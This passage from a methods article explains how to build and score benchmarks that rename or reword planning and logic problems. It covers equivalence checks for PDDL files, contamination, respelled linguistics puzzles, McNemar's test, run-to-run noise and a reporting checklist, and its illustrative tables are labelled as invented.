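| overcome b from a | province a, pain b | a craves b, b craves a, province b, harmony |

The goal is now true, but each block is sitting on the other. The original rules forbid the first step because the blue block isn't clear. Some obvious checks miss this fault.

| Check | Result |
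|---|---|
| look for any plan in the renamed version | finds one, so the fault goes unnoticed |
| translate the original plan into the renamed version | the plan still works, so the fault goes unnoticed |
| translate a plan from the renamed version back | catches the fault if the plan uses the loophole |
| compare the shortest plans | two steps instead of four |
| compare all reachable states | 11 states instead of five |
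| compare each action's preconditions and effects | "province x" is missing from "attack x" |

An extra precondition has the opposite effect. Every plan for the renamed version still works in the original, but some of the original plans no longer work after renaming. Leaving out a whole action has the same effect, and Lequen and colleagues study this case, in which one task matches only part of another. Detecting these faults therefore requires translating plans in both directions and trying several plans for each task, because any one plan might happen to avoid the fault.

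Comparing every reachable state and move is much more thorough. With five blocks there are 866 states, which a computer can compare almost instantly, but with ten there are more than 100 million. Small tasks usually expose an error in the rules, because the same rules apply however many blocks there are. This comparison also works for re-encodings such as the walk along five squares.

For a plain renaming, comparing the actions is the strongest check and takes the least computation. A program translates each action's preconditions, add effects and delete effects into the new names and tests whether they equal those in the new file. Blocksworld has four types of action, so this takes 12 comparisons, plus two per task, one for the starting state and one for the goal. If all the comparisons succeed and no two old names share a new one, the versions are isomorphic by definition, so there is no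 need to run a planner.

### Solvable is not the same as equivalent

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu replaced duplicate names, which would have merged two facts into one. They also used a symbolic solver to confirm that each renamed task had a solution, but this check alone would not have caught the faulty Blocksworld above.

Solvability can be a very poor test of whether a file describes the intended task. In related work, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to translate English task descriptions into PDDL. Of GPT-4o's files, 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the requested one. Some errors were fairly superficial. The models often added object types that the domain didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the check ignored them.

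Zuo and colleagues' equivalence check turns each task's starting state and goal into a graph, then looks for a way to match the objects in one task with those in the other. It first adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, because two correct files can state the same goal differently. In the two-block task, "blue is on red" and "blue is on red and red is on the table" describe the same final state, although with a third block they might not. Zuo and colleagues prove that the check accepts all equivalent pairs of tasks and no others, provided that both tasks use the same domain file. The check therefore wouldn't detect a missing precondition, which is an error in the domain file.

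Shrinah and colleagues built D-VAL, which searches for a mapping between two domain files when nobody has recorded one. They tested it on Drew McDermott's Mystery domain from 1998 and the transport domain it disguises. After some changes to make the files suit the tool, D-VAL confirmed the match and mapped "overcome" to load, "feast" to move and "succumb" to unload. It took less than 43 seconds on every pair of domains in their tests. However, it would also accept a version with macro-operators and shorter plans.

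All these checks apply to formal files, but many models are given the problem in English. If the file is correct but the English template leaves out a rule, a model may give the two-step plan above, which is consistent with the text, and the validator will count it as a failure. Handa and colleagues had two experts review their English domain descriptions, and three annotators rated a small sample of questions for soundness and clarity, giving an average of 4.2 out of 5. Raters can still miss a missing rule when the text reads well. It would be safer to have someone who hasn't seen the PDDL reconstruct it from the text, and then compare the two files.

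Where no formal description exists, equivalence is a matter of judgement. For *IsoSci*, a benchmark of paired science questions, three language models rated 429 candidate pairs on criteria such as logical equivalence and equal difficulty. Only 217 pairs passed, and the final benchmark has 144. Two annotators with doctoral-level training then judged a sample of 50 candidate pairs. They agreed on 42, including 17 that the language models had accepted, and rejected one of those 17. That is a good result, but the standard for equivalence is loose. In one of the paper's example pairs, the first question asks for the pressure of a gas and needs only multiplication and division, while the second asks for the acidity of a solution and needs a square root and a logarithm.

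### Keeping everything else the same

Two equivalent tasks can still make an unfair comparison if the prompts or the test conditions differ.

The most obvious difference is length, because random strings take up more tokens. If an action's new name is eight tokens longer than the old one, a plan with 100 such steps is 800 tokens longer each time the model writes it out, which a reasoning model may do many times. Short invented words avoid much of this. They can't match the length of the original names exactly for every model, because models divide text into tokens differently, but a benchmark can report the average name length for each model. Obadinma and Zhu also looked at perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Their results suggest that neither unusual text nor very long prompts were the main reason for the failures they found.

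The order of the facts should stay the same too. In one PlanBench test, the model is shown a solved task and must then plan the same task with its goals in a different order. GPT-4 could have copied the plan from the example, yet it gave a valid plan in only 461 of 600 cases. There is no score for an exact repeat of the example, so it's unclear how many of the failures came from the new order. Accidental reordering is easy to overlook, because a program that sorts facts alphabetically will put them in a different order when their names change.

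If the original prompt includes a solved example, the renamed prompt needs the same example with its names changed to match. If the examples come from other domains, as they did for Corrêa and colleagues, neither version shows the model how to solve the test tasks.

A model that can run code may write a small search program, which will work equally well with any names. This can make the gap between versions of a problem disappear without showing that the model itself reasons equally well about each one. Testing models with tools is still worthwhile, since many people use them that way, but it should be a separate condition.

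The reasoning budget should be the same in every version and large enough that few answers reach it. Rerunning unfinished tasks with a higher limit shows whether the model just needed more reasoning. Designers also have to decide in advance how to treat an answer that uses an old name, such as "unstack" in a renamed task. They should mark it as a formatting error and report separately whether the underlying plan was valid.

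Even with all these controls, rewriting a problem changes its wording. A paraphrase that keeps the original setting and names shows how much the change in wording alone moves a model's score. If accuracy falls by three points with a paraphrase and by five with a new story, only about two points are due to the story. Handa and colleagues wrote up to five phrasings for each object, action and fact, and a benchmark could use such a collection to generate paraphrases automatically.

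A benchmark that renames the terms in a problem should include both meaningless and misleading names, with separate results for each. It also needs several sets of each kind, as in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, so that one unusually hard set doesn't determine the result.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems, or something close to them, were in a model's training data. New tasks rule out memorised answers, but they don't make the domain new. A new Blocksworld task still uses rules that textbooks have explained for decades. In *Planetarium*, for example, the models kept adding types to Gripper and Blocksworld files even though the prompt contained a domain file without any. Published versions of Gripper, and to a lesser extent of Blocksworld, often have types, so the models were probably following what they had learned in training instead of the domain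 file in the prompt.

Renaming doesn't solve the problem permanently, since the renamed tasks may also end up in training data. Mystery Blocksworld has been public since 2022, and several of its words come from McDermott's 1998 domain, where they had other meanings. "Feast", for example, meant moving a vehicle in that domain but means unstacking a block in PlanBench. A model that has seen both meanings might be confused or helped by the words, and its score wouldn't show which.

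| Measure | What it prevents or reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| new tasks in a known domain | prevents memorised answers | the model may know a method for the domain |
| fresh random names for each test | prevents learning one published set of names | the model may recognise the domain from its rules |
| newly invented domains | prevents knowledge of that particular domain | the domain may resemble an old one, and is new only until publication |
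| a private test set | prevents training on published copies | outsiders can't inspect the tasks for mistakes |
| reading the reasoning | reveals when a model names the domain | a model may recognise a domain without writing so |

Fresh names are the easiest of these to produce, because a program can generate a new set for every test, and they should be standard practice. But they do little to stop a model from recognising the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues disguised with random strings.

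Invented domains are the best way to test whether knowledge of a domain matters, but they take more work. The author has to make sure that the tasks are neither trivial nor impossible, and has to write a version with sensible names to compare with the renamed one. If renaming lowers accuracy as much in an invented domain as in a familiar one, the loss must come from the missing word cues, since the model had no knowledge of the invented domain to lose.

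Testing a commercial model means sending the prompts to the company that runs it, so the protection a private test set offers depends as much on the agreement with that company as on the decision not to publish. If the makers release part of the benchmark for training or practice, they should release or withhold each problem family as a whole, because a model trained on one version of a task has effectively seen the answer to all the others.

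Reasoning traces are useful for sorting results. A benchmark can report scores separately for the domains that a model named and those it didn't.

### Reworded zebra puzzles

A well-known logic puzzle describes five houses in a row and asks who owns the zebra. Clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" link the residents' pets, drinks and other attributes, and the solver fills in a grid with five categories of five items. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) rewrote this puzzle and a similar one attributed to Einstein, both of which are widely available online with their solutions.

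They first translated the clues into symbols, so that the example becomes A = B, and then generated new text from the symbols. The baseline version only rephrases the clues in a uniform way. Others replace between one and all five categories, for instance drinks with hobbies. Another version keeps the categories and changes only the items, for example from yellow to azure.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. When all five categories were replaced, their scores were close to the 20% expected from random guessing. They did about as badly when only the items changed, although making a house azure instead of yellow shouldn't make any deduction harder. This strongly suggests that the models had memorized the published solution. DeepSeek-R1 did better, scoring high until more than two categories had changed.

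The rephrased baseline was useful because most models did better on the zebra puzzle with the rephrased clues than with the original text. Comparing only with the original would have understated the effect of the new words. The study used only two puzzles and three versions of each kind of change, so it provides little evidence about logic puzzles in general. Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles but tested only open models on them, so it is unknown how the GPT models would have done on puzzles they couldn't have memorised.

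### LingOly-TOO and its respelled languages

The most thoroughly validated design of this kind comes from language puzzles. In a Linguistics Olympiad problem, contestants see words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the rules and translate some more. They don't need to know the language beforehand, but a model that already knows it (Welsh, for example) can skip the reasoning. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by respelling the language in each of 82 problems from the United Kingdom's competition.

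Exchanging letters at random would ruin many of the problems. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" depends on the last vowel before it: -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair are pronounced with a similar position of the lips and tongue, which helps a solver see the pattern. A respelling may exchange the whole pair e, i with o, u. If it exchanged only e with o, the pairs would no longer make sense as sounds, and the problem would become much harder or impossible.

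Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each problem, stating which letters can be swapped freely, which must change together and which must stay the same. In a Somali problem, t becomes d after the throat sounds written q, c, x and ’, so these four may be swapped only with each other, while t and d stay fixed. The rules also preserve loanwords that help solvers get started, such as *bòkòsè*, a word in the southern African language Taa that many contestants guessed meant "box". A program then generated up to six respellings of each problem, which brought the total to 6,995 questions, including the originals.

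Experts on the team checked the results, and two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists confirmed that a sample of the respelled problems could still be solved by the same steps. Khouja and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 172 people each received either the original or a respelled version of one of six easy problems. Those given respelled versions scored 5.7 points lower. Unfamiliar spelling therefore makes a problem somewhat harder even when the logic is unchanged, and few benchmarks measure this effect.

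The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the respelled ones. On the six problems from the human trial, reasoning models lost 5.8 points, almost exactly as much as people did. Their larger loss on the whole benchmark may mean that they relied on knowledge of the languages to solve the harder problems, or that unfamiliar spelling lowers scores more on those problems, for people as well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a human trial with hard problems.

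Several further tests support the first explanation. When Khouja and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the questions, without the information needed to solve them, it still answered 8% of the original versions correctly, in one case by translating a sentence into Welsh, but only 2% of the respelled ones. The losses from respelling were especially large for some widely spoken languages, with average drops of nearly 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian problems. Respelling also lowered models' scores on five problems from 2025 that hadn't yet appeared online, by about as much as on the rest. The models can't have memorised those answers, so knowledge of the languages is the more likely cause.

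The test of token effects is less convincing. Respelled words break up into unusual tokens, which might make them harder to process. Khouja and colleagues put dashes between all the letters so that both versions would break up in the same way, and tested the multilingual model Aya-23-35B. Its scores didn't improve, and they conclude that tokens probably don't explain the effect of respelling. But respelling lowered the score from 8.7% to 5.0% with normal text, and only from 5.1% to 4.5% with dashes. The gap nearly vanished because the original version got harder, as one would expect if familiar tokens had been part of its advantage. The scores are too low for the experiment to show whether tokens matter.

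Results also varied between respellings of the same problem, and a few respellings raised a model's score. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst version of each question, GPT-5's score fell from 0.48 to 0.29. Part of that fall must be due to chance, since the lowest of six results will usually be below their average even if all six versions are equally hard.

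## Measuring a reformulation gap

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition tasks with their original names and 231 when random strings replaced those names. The gap looks larger on some measures than on others, and these totals are enough to calculate only three of the five most useful measures.

### Five measures of the same results

A task's result flips if the model solves only one of the two versions. The task counts as lost if the model solves only the original, and as gained if it solves only the new version.

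| Measure | Definition | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| absolute gap | original accuracy minus accuracy on the new version | 68.1% − 64.2% = 3.9 points |
| relative drop | absolute gap divided by original accuracy | 14 / 245 = 5.7% |
| flip share | lost and gained tasks as a share of all tasks | unknown |
| worst-version accuracy | accuracy on the version with the lowest score | 64.2% |
| all-version share | share of problem families solved in every version | unknown |

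The totals show only that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 more tasks than it gained after renaming. The domain results that Corrêa and colleagues published narrow the possible overlap a little. The model solved 18 fewer tasks in total across seven domains and four more in Transport, so at least 22 results changed. As many as 180, half the benchmark, could have changed if the tasks it solved in the two versions overlapped as little as the domain totals allow. The all-version share (tasks solved in both versions) is therefore between 41% and 63%.

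The absolute gap and the relative drop are easy to confuse, especially when both appear as percentages, and neither means much without the original accuracy. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks, a gap of 14.7 points and a relative drop of 25.9%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 233 tasks to 203, which is 8.3 points or 12.9%. GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of the tasks it had solved, a relative drop of 100%, but its absolute gap was 5.6 points, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

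Worst-version accuracy matters most when someone is searching for names that lower a model's accuracy, as with optimised names. Chance also lowers it, as it did with the respelled language puzzles. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten versions, and each version has 100 tasks, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average. Testing the worst-scoring version again in a fresh set of runs corrects for this.

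The all-version share is stricter, since the model may fail on a different version in each family. Adding versions to a benchmark can only lower the share or leave it unchanged, so it can't be used to compare benchmarks with different numbers of versions. Khouja and colleagues score each question by the version the model does worst on, which gives the same measure when every answer is either right or wrong.

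### Lost and gained tasks

Because both versions come from the same tasks, it is natural to compare their results task by task. A task that is hard under any name then drops out of the comparison instead of adding noise.

McNemar's exact test does this for right-or-wrong results. It ignores every task with the same result in both versions and looks only at the flips. If renaming made no difference, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With n flips, of which k are of the rarer kind, the two-sided p-value is

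p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of n. (If the losses and gains are equal, p is 1.)

In the gradual renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 of 40 tasks with the original names and 16 of the same 40 with all names replaced. Those totals don't show which tasks flipped, so the flip counts in this table are invented for illustration, though all of them fit the totals.

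| Lost | Gained | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 19 | 8 | 0.052 |
| 24 | 13 | 0.099 |

For the second row, fifteen coin tosses can come out in 32,768 ways, and 1 + 15 + 105 = 121 of these have two gains or fewer. Doubling that count gives p = 242 / 32,768, or about 0.007. With 19 lost and 8 gained, the difference is still 11 tasks, but p is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

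The last two rows are possible but unlikely. In the third, the model would solve 8 of the 13 tasks it had failed before and only 8 of the 27 it had solved, as if renaming helped on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. If the two results for each task were independent, about 16 losses and 5 gains would be typical, and p would be about 0.03. In practice, the two results usually agree more often than that. The drop is therefore probably more than luck, but printing the flip counts, which takes one line, would settle the question.

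The number of flips matters even more for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. With a net loss of 14 tasks, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if there were 44 flips or fewer. The true number could be anything from 22 to 180, so we can't tell from the published totals whether the model's gap is larger than chance would produce.

### Four versions or four attempts

A model can fail a renamed task that it would also have failed on a second attempt at the original. Suppose it has a 90% chance of solving any version of any task, with independent errors. If a task has four versions, the model will solve all of them only 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time. Four attempts at one unchanged prompt would all succeed at the same rate, so the drop from 90% comes from random errors rather than reformulation.

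Flip shares have the same problem. For the same 90% model, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of results will flip between any two attempts, whether or not the names changed. McNemar's test accounts for this because random flips go both ways, but the flip share and the all-version share don't.

Real models do change their answers this much. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest with identical prompts. On one set of 18 flawed items, Anthropic's Opus 5 correctly rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18.

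Gemini 2.5 Pro's planning results changed between two versions of the study by Corrêa and colleagues. In the first, the model solved 155 original tasks and 146 renamed ones. In the later version, it solved 161 and 142, so the gap grew from 2.5 percentage points to 5.3. In Blocksworld, replacing names with random strings surprisingly raised the number of solved tasks from 21 to 28 in the first version, but lowered it from 28 to 25 in the later one. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-5's results are the same in both versions, so the tasks probably didn't change. Gemini was most likely rerun on the same tasks, though the model or its settings may also have changed. In either case, the Blocksworld gain is too unreliable to support a theory.

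The remedy is to run every version, including the original, several times. Evaluators can then compare the score from one attempt at each of four versions with the score from four attempts at the original. Only the difference between these two scores is due to reformulation.

Renaming only the tasks that a model has already solved saves money but creates an artificial gap. The 90% model scores 100% on the selected originals by construction and 90% on anything it tries next, including the same prompts.

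### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026 that combines repeated attempts and related prompts into a single score. The benchmark has 544 elementary text and image prompts. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The four prompts in a family are therefore closely related, but they may not be equally hard.

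Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total. The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code.

The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. The top five models passed an average of 85.8% of families, although each could solve every family at least once. Astra could solve the remaining 7.6% of families but not consistently, compared with 80.1% for the least consistent model.

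If Astra's errors were independent, it would have answered all 16 versions correctly in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), well below the actual 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, which makes them real weak spots rather than scattered slips. Astra got 2.2% of answers wrong, and all of those errors fell in 7.6% of the families, so each failed family had on average between four and five wrong answers out of 16.

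The family score doesn't show whether the weak spots come from rewording, because a model has 16 chances to fail and any failure could come from repeating the same prompt. Kelly and colleagues also define a score for getting a single prompt right four times out of four, but comparing the two isn't fair because the second has only four chances to fail. The six samples per prompt would allow a better comparison. If a model answered a prompt correctly c times out of six, a random choice of four attempts is all correct with probability C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), which is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. This probability, averaged over the four prompts in a family, can be compared with the product of their success rates, which is the chance of getting one attempt right on each prompt.

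Two features of the benchmark limit what can be concluded from it about planning. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The designers also kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so failures are more common than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Humans scored 90.8% on a single attempt at the seeds, which is lower than the top models' single-attempt scores and can't be compared with the family scores.

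### What thirty runs show

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measures how much results vary between runs when nothing else changes. It ran 12 models and 10 prompting strategies 30 times each on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and questions that need facts from several articles. On the multi-article questions, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a single run of each would fail to show the better one winning about a quarter of the time. For o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the head-to-head figure was 88%.

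The obvious remedies didn't help much. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, left the spread about as wide as before. Potatmitis and colleagues suspect causes that act before the token is chosen, such as how providers batch requests on their servers. Clearer prompts and better programs for reading the answers raised the average scores but not the consistency. Increasing the reasoning effort on three reasoning models used more tokens without reliably improving scores or consistency.

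*ReasonBENCH*'s breakdown of the variance helps explain why total scores can be stable while individual answers aren't. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1% of the variance. Roughly a quarter remained unexplained, and that remainder would include cases where a model answers the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. *ReasonBENCH* contains no equivalent versions of the same problem, and it tested all the prompting strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Its figures are therefore a reason to take noise seriously, but they don't estimate how much noise a frontier model would show on planning tasks.

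Repeated runs also make small gaps detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs shrinks the first and leaves the second alone. If a gap has data variance D and prediction variance P per task, its standard error with N tasks and K runs of each version is

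√((D + P/K) / N).

For the 90% model, D is zero and P is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.2 points with one run of each version and 2.1 points with four runs of each. So a single run of each could easily show a gap of five or six points even when the true gap is zero.

Wang's example compares two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired comparison of single runs, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging over runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing two versions of a benchmark.

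### Many tasks, one vocabulary

When all the tasks share one set of new names, as in Mystery Blocksworld, McNemar's test can measure the effect of those names quite precisely, but not the effect of a different set. QwQ-32B's scores on the same puzzles ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the names used.

Suppose a benchmark uses five vocabularies and finds gaps of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 points (again invented). The average is 15 points, but with only five values the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28. The interval would narrow with more vocabularies, but hardly at all with thousands more tasks.

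The clustered bootstrap is a common way to get valid confidence intervals from grouped data. A program draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original data, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of small changes to French test questions, drew 10,000 samples this way, keeping all questions about the same reading passage together. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the benchmark's intervals also come from 10,000 samples, grouped by family.

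Results on a planning benchmark are usually grouped by both task and vocabulary, because every task appears in several vocabularies and every vocabulary covers many tasks. The program should resample both. Resampling only tasks would treat the vocabularies as fixed and make the confidence interval too narrow.

Benchmarks with many models and versions also involve many significance tests. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

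### Floors, ceilings and difficulty

If a reformulation gap is measured only as the absolute drop in score, the weakest models can look the most robust, because their scores have little room to fall. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in 15,858 multiple-choice questions and tested 23 models. The 11 models that had scored above 75% lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Llama-3.2-1B, which had scored about what guessing would give (25.7%), lost 0.9 points, and Gemma 3 270M gained 0.3.

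That experiment also shows that a p-value does not measure the size of a gap. It had so many questions that even Llama-3.2-1B's 0.9-point loss was highly significant under McNemar's test. Some of the larger losses may be due to faulty rewrites rather than sensitivity to wording. One rewrite changed the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities", which is not an established term.

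Perfect scores can also hide differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 both solved all 45 Spanner tasks with the original names, but when random strings replaced the names, Gemini solved 44 and GPT-5 only 38. The original scores don't show whether either model could have solved harder tasks.

The size of a gap depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A model might score 100% on easy tasks in both versions, fall from 80% to 40% on medium ones, and fall from 5% to zero on hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its gap would be 15 points. On a benchmark with 80% medium tasks and 10% each easy and hard, the same model's gap would be 32.5 points.

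Reporting results separately for each difficulty level avoids this, as long as the designer fixes the levels beforehand, using a measure such as the length of the shortest plan. Sorting tasks by how well the model did on the originals would bring back the selection problem described above. The easiest tasks are also worth checking. Of the 126 Blocksworld tasks that Debnath and colleagues' search program solved, 15 had goals that were already true at the start, so the right plan was to do nothing.

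### Tokens, cost and kinds of failure

A model may keep its accuracy under new names by using more computation, so token use and cost should be reported alongside accuracy. Dividing the time or money used per attempt by the success rate gives the amount per solved task, which reflects both. When irrelevant words replaced the original names, o1-preview took about twice as long per attempt but nearly four times as long per solved task (157 seconds against 41).

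The total cost must include failed attempts, because they cost money too. To measure how much extra reasoning the new names require, however, it is better to compare token counts only on tasks that the model solved in both versions. Otherwise, the average for the renamed version covers a different and probably easier set of tasks.

A failure can be an answer cut off at the token limit, a formatting error, an unknown name, an action that isn't allowed, a plan that misses the goal, or a false claim that no plan exists. Researchers can identify most of these from the validator's output and the model's stop signal, without extra work. If they don't record the type of failure, different problems look alike. For example, Debnath and colleagues allowed 2,048 output tokens and asked the model to reason through the states first, so some of its failures may have been unfinished answers.

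When a model writes a formal description for a solver, the failure count should also include descriptions that run but represent the wrong problem. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) examined 600 PDDL descriptions from the Planetarium benchmark, and all 187 of the wrong ones ran without an error.

### A reporting checklist

- the exact model, date, reasoning setting and token limit
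- the number of families, versions, vocabularies and runs
- accuracy on every version, with the absolute gap and its interval
- lost and gained tasks for each comparison, and the same counts for two runs of the original
- the all-version share beside the share solved in equally many attempts at the original
- results by difficulty level
- tokens, cut-off answers and cost, including failed attempts
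- failures by type

This sample table shows the main results for an imaginary model tested on 200 families, with several runs of each version. All the numbers are invented. The "lost" and "gained" columns compare one run of each version with the first run of the original.

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in points (95% interval) | Relative drop | Lost | Gained | Tokens per attempt | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
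| original | 80% | – | – | – | – | 6,000 | 1% |
| original, second run | 80% | 0 | 0% | 12 | 12 | 6,000 | 1% |
| paraphrase | 79% | 1 (−2 to 4) | 1% | 14 | 12 | 6,200 | 1% |
| invented words | 72% | 8 (3 to 13) | 10% | 28 | 12 | 9,000 | 4% |
| misleading words | 60% | 20 (11 to 29) | 25% | 50 | 10 | 8,500 | 3% |

The imaginary model solves the original problem in all four attempts for 68% of the families. When it gets one attempt at each of the four different versions instead, it solves all four for 47% of the families. Reformulation therefore lowers its score by 21 points on this measure. If only the 47% were reported, readers could attribute every failure to the new wording, even though the model also fails on some families when the wording stays the same.
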